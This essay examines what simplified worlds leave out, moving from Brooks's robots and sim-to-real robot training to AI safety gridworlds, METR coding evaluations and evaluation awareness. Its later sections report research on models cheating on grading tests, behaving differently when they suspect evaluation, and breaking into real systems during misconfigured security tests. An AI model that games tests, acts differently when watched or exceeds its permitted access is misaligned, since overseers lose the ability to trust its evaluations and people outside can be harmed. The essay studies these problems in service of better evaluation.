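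Dreyfus had made a similar complaint about the features Winston chose for his arches. Brooks applied it more widely, and it fits SHRDLU very well. Someone had already decided that the scene contained a thing called B1, that B1 was a block and that its colour was worth recording. Using a real camera did not always avoid the problem. Around 1970, Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, moved among large blocks and wedges. The researchers painted the faces of these objects different colours and lit the rooms well, which made the edges much easier to find.

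Brooks therefore built robots that had to work in ordinary rooms from the start, without a central description of the scene. He connected sensors to motors through layers of simple programs that all ran at once, and a higher layer could override a lower one. His first such robot, Allen, had three:

1. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, using distances that it measured with sound.
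2. The next made it wander, by choosing a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them.

Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. One program steered the robot until it stood in front of a can, but sent no message to the program for the arm. Instead, the arm started to move when wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped. The arm brought the hand to the can, and the fingers closed when something came between them. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground using 57 small programs, none of which contained a plan for walking.

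Some critics thought Brooks had ruled out all internal models. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective with the same title as his paper, quotes his later reply that he rejected traditional representation and explicit goals but allowed "partial models of the world".

The philosopher David Kirsh answered Brooks the same year in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" He accepted that a creature may do a lot by reacting to what it senses now, but he argued that people also plan for next week and talk about things that aren't there. Nobody could tell Herbert to leave the cans on Maria's desk because she was saving them. In 1993 Brooks started to build a humanoid robot, Cog, which did not reach language or planning either. The approach did produce a useful robotic vacuum cleaner, and iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, sold millions of them.

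Brooks had expected language to come fairly easily after movement. He pointed out that evolution took around three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and far less to get from insects to people. But how long evolution took may be a poor guide to what engineers will find difficult. Language models learned to converse and write plans without first learning to walk or pick up cans.

*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks from the early 1990s, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. It proposed using operating systems and databases instead. These are cheaper than robots, and they are real environments because a deleted file is gone whether or not the researcher expected it. They are also already symbolic. Files have names and sizes because people needed them, not to help an artificial intelligence program.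 This was a good answer to Brooks for work on computers, where language model agents now do much of their work, but it doesn't help robots with tasks such as finding a chair.

### From a simulated hand to a real one

Robot researchers can measure what their simulations leave out. They train a control program in simulation, run it unchanged on a real robot, and compare the results. They start in simulation because a simulated robot doesn't wear out and thousands of copies can practise at once.

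Movements learned in simulation can go wrong on a real robot for several reasons. Friction between a finger and a block depends on dust, sweat and wear, and simulators calculate contact between objects only approximately. Real motors respond late, and real cameras shift slightly on their mounts. Training can make the problem worse because it favours any movement that scores well, including one that works only because of an error in the simulator. If simulated fingers can sink a little way into a block before being pushed out, training may produce a grip that relies on this.

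*Domain randomisation* reduces these failures by varying the simulation instead of trying to make it exact. Let $\xi$ stand for one complete setting of the simulator, including friction, masses, delays and lighting, and let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be how well the control program $\pi$ does in that setting. The researchers choose a range of settings $p$ and look for the program with the best average over the range:

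$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

A program that relied on one exact value of friction would fail in most of these settings, so training removes that reliance. If the range is wide enough, the real world may differ from the training settings no more than another random setting would.

In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate cubes, pyramids, cylinders and similar solids, using only simulated pictures with random, often unrealistic colours and patterns. On real photographs, it located the objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Unlike SHRDLU, which dealt with nearly the same shapes, the network had to find them in a picture.

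The following year OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn a child's block to a requested position. In simulation the researchers varied friction by 30 per cent either way and made some blocks half as heavy again as others, among many other changes. They counted how many times in a row the hand succeeded before it dropped the block or got stuck, up to a limit of 50:

| Training | Test | Median successes in a row |
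|---|---|---|
| With randomisation | Simulation | 50 |
| With randomisation | Real hand | 13 |
| Without randomisation | Real hand | 0 |

The hand worked only with randomisation, and even then it lost most of the performance achieved in simulation. In 2019 the same group used the hand on a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network only had to turn them. From the hardest scrambles, the hand finished in 20 per cent of attempts. It failed at the movements, which SHRDLU had only to plan because its simulation carried them out perfectly.

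In a 2021 DeepMind study, robots stacked oddly shaped objects that could roll or slide off one another. A program trained in simulation stacked the combinations it had practised in about 68 per cent of attempts on real robots, and in about 82 per cent after further training on data from those robots. A little experience with the real objects thus supplied something the simulation lacked.

More recent projects use far more simulated experience. In VIRAL (late 2025), NVIDIA researchers and their colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk between tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. The real robot repeated this cycle up to 54 times without any training on real data. The researchers varied the simulation's lighting, materials and camera delays, but also adjusted it to match measurements of the real robot's hands and cameras. Training often failed with less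 computing power.

In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI reported that MolmoBot, a model trained on 1.8 million simulated demonstrations, succeeded in 79.2 per cent of attempts to pick up and place objects on real tables in four settings. π0.5, a leading model trained largely on real robots' movements, succeeded in 39.2 per cent of attempts in the same test. At MolmoBot's success rate, a robot would move five objects in a row without a failure about 31 per cent of the time, if failures were independent.

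These results are evidence that skills learned in a simplified world can carry over to the real one, even when the simulation is wrong in thousands of details. But the researchers had to know which details to vary. They could allow for uncertain friction because they knew that friction mattered, and they could check the result by watching a real block fall. Nobody has listed everything that might matter when a child offers to trade a frog for a squirtgun, which may be why training on varied text worked better for common sense than any attempt to simulate it.

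### A box in the corner of a grid

Researchers also use simplified worlds to study whether artificial intelligence systems behave safely. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind presented eight environments, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten. A learning program moves around the grid one square at a time and receives points.

In one grid, a box stands between the program's starting square and its goal. The program loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the program can never get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the program could still push it back. The designers kept a second score, hidden from the program, that subtracted ten points for a box in a corner. Other grids tested whether a program would avoid being switched off, or raise its score without doing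 the job.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning methods. On problems like the one with the box, both learned to earn the visible points but did badly on the hidden score. The visible points didn't depend on what happened to the box, so the test may look unfair. The designers answered that nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so a safe system would need some general tendency to avoid changes it can't undo.

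The grids kept the conflict between what a program is rewarded for and what its designers want, but left out cameras, language, other people and, most importantly, the question of what counts as damage. In a corner of the grid, one line of code can define damage. In a kitchen, a system would have to know that it's fine to move a chair but not to leave the milk out of the fridge. The designers supplied this judgement themselves when they wrote the hidden score, much as Brooks said researchers had done in his example of the chair.

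The grids have nonetheless held up well as a minimalist idealisation. Large language models that write software sometimes cheat on the tests that grade their work, which is the same conflict in a much richer setting. Leike and colleagues described their environments as minimal safety checks. They considered a method that failed in the grids unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated, but did not suggest that a method that passed would be safe in a kitchen.

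### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Researchers now compare simplified tasks with real work mainly in software, because a computer can grade a program by running tests on it. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38 per cent of its solutions passed the tests that the projects' own developers had written. METR then examined solutions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. They lacked documentation, tests for the new code, or code tidy enough for other programmers to work on later. Repairing a solution that had passed took an estimated 26 minutes on average.

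METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026, using AI models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. Maintainers of some of the projects said they would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also turned down about a third of the human solutions that their projects had accepted, and METR adjusted for this. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments.

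A good solution can also fail to save time. In an early 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. This result is out of date. When METR tried again with newer models, the results suggested a speed-up, but many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

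Later evaluations suggest that the gap moved to harder work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought, with some uncertainty, that the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

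An automatic test works only if someone has decided beforehand what a good result is and written it down precisely. On a research project, deciding this is a large part of the work, so an automatically graded task can be extremely hard and still leave out something the job requires. The scores overstated real usefulness, but they were still somewhat informative about it, because half of the human reviews ended in a pass.

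### When the system may know it is a test

In one of DeepMind's gridworlds, the designers wanted the program to behave the same way whether or not a supervisor was present. The program lost 30 points for taking a short cut they wanted it to avoid, but only when a marker at the edge of the grid showed that the supervisor was there. The hidden score penalised the short cut every time.

The researchers controlled the marker in the gridworld, but a test of a language model may contain clues that nobody intended to put there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December, with the details in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, according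 to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

A model might consider this possibility without concluding that it is true, and then carry on as usual. But the figure makes a good overall score much less reassuring. Suppose that a model considers the possibility in 960 of 1,000 runs and behaves well in 990, which gives it an overall score of 99 per cent. The ten bad runs might be spread evenly, in which case the model misbehaves about 1 per cent of the time whether or not it considers the possibility. But the score would be the same if all ten were among the 40 runs in which it did not consider it, and then it would misbehave in a quarter of those.

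Even a perfect record would leave a lot of doubt. At 95 per cent confidence, 40 clean runs rule out only a misbehaviour rate above about 7 per cent, while a thousand would rule out a rate above about 0.3 per cent. The 40 runs may also include some in which the model detected the test without writing anything about it.

Telling a model that its users are real doesn't solve this. In experiments in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this still indicated 15 to 55 per cent of the time that they were being evaluated. The figure rose when the text read like something an AI researcher would write. The most serious dangers are the hardest to simulate realistically. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of them arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a model might reasonably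 take such a task for a test, however well it is written.

How much does the suspicion change what models do? The evidence is mixed:

- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.
- Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that when reasoning models stated that they were being tested, it had little effect on their behaviour, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).
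- In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's only went from 57 to 53. The author had spent a couple of days on the work and called it very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did *worse* in the tests.

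Hsu and Arnesen's result is the most surprising, and their explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose improved their results, while telling them a wrong purpose made the results worse. For example, a model that guesses that a test measures persistence may ignore a warning it would have obeyed in real use.

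If they are right, nobody can correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness, because the effect depends on what the model takes the test to be about and can raise or lower the score. Developers could at least report the effect. cheema's 2026 post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of one set of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the choices changed.

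A supposedly simulated setting can also turn out to be real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. The cases show that calling a test a simulation is weak protection against real damage, since the damage doesn't depend on what anyone believed, though they can't show directly what the models would have done without that assurance.

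OpenAI has tried to avoid staged settings. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers remove users' identities from real conversations and replay them with the new model. The user's words then contain nothing artificial for the model to notice. But the method can only cover the kinds of request that people already make, so it is least useful for the high-stakes tasks that worried AISI.

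### Four questions for a toy domain

Anyone who wants to draw a wider conclusion from a simplified setting can ask:

1. What did the designers remove?
2. Who, or what, did the work that the removed part would have required?
3. Does the difficulty come back when somebody restores that part?
4. Has anyone measured transfer to the setting that matters?

An MIT demonstration from around 1970 used real blocks rather than simulated ones. A camera looked at a structure made of white wooden blocks against a black background, and a robot arm built a copy from spare blocks. The designers had removed curved shapes, rough surfaces and uneven light, so the people who painted the blocks and placed the lamps had already separated the objects from their surroundings. The difficulty would have returned in a less controlled scene, because the programs could not have handled even simple curved objects or strong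 texture.

The demonstration was poor evidence that a robot could soon tidy a kitchen, but better evidence about the steps after seeing, such as choosing the order in which to place the blocks, because nobody had done those for the program. The second question, who did the removed work, usually matters most, and its answer may differ for each part of the same system. The omission is harmless if the task never needed that work, as with the colour of Bohr's electron, but if a researcher did it, the result is partly the researcher's own work.

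Restoring the omitted parts of a simulation one at a time is more informative than moving straight to the real world. When a robot hand fails on a real block, the cause might be friction, delay or the camera. If researchers add a delay to the simulation and the simulated hand starts dropping blocks, they have found one cause.

Measuring transfer takes more than one success outside the simulation. In 2024 Xuanlin Li and colleagues ran several robot control programs both in simulation and on real robots, and checked whether the programs ranked in the same order in both. A simulation can give scores that are far too high and still be useful if it reliably shows which program is better. Safety tests need more than a ranking, because people have to know whether a model's actual rate of misbehaviour is low enough to release it. That requires comparing test results directly with real use, which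 OpenAI has begun to do.
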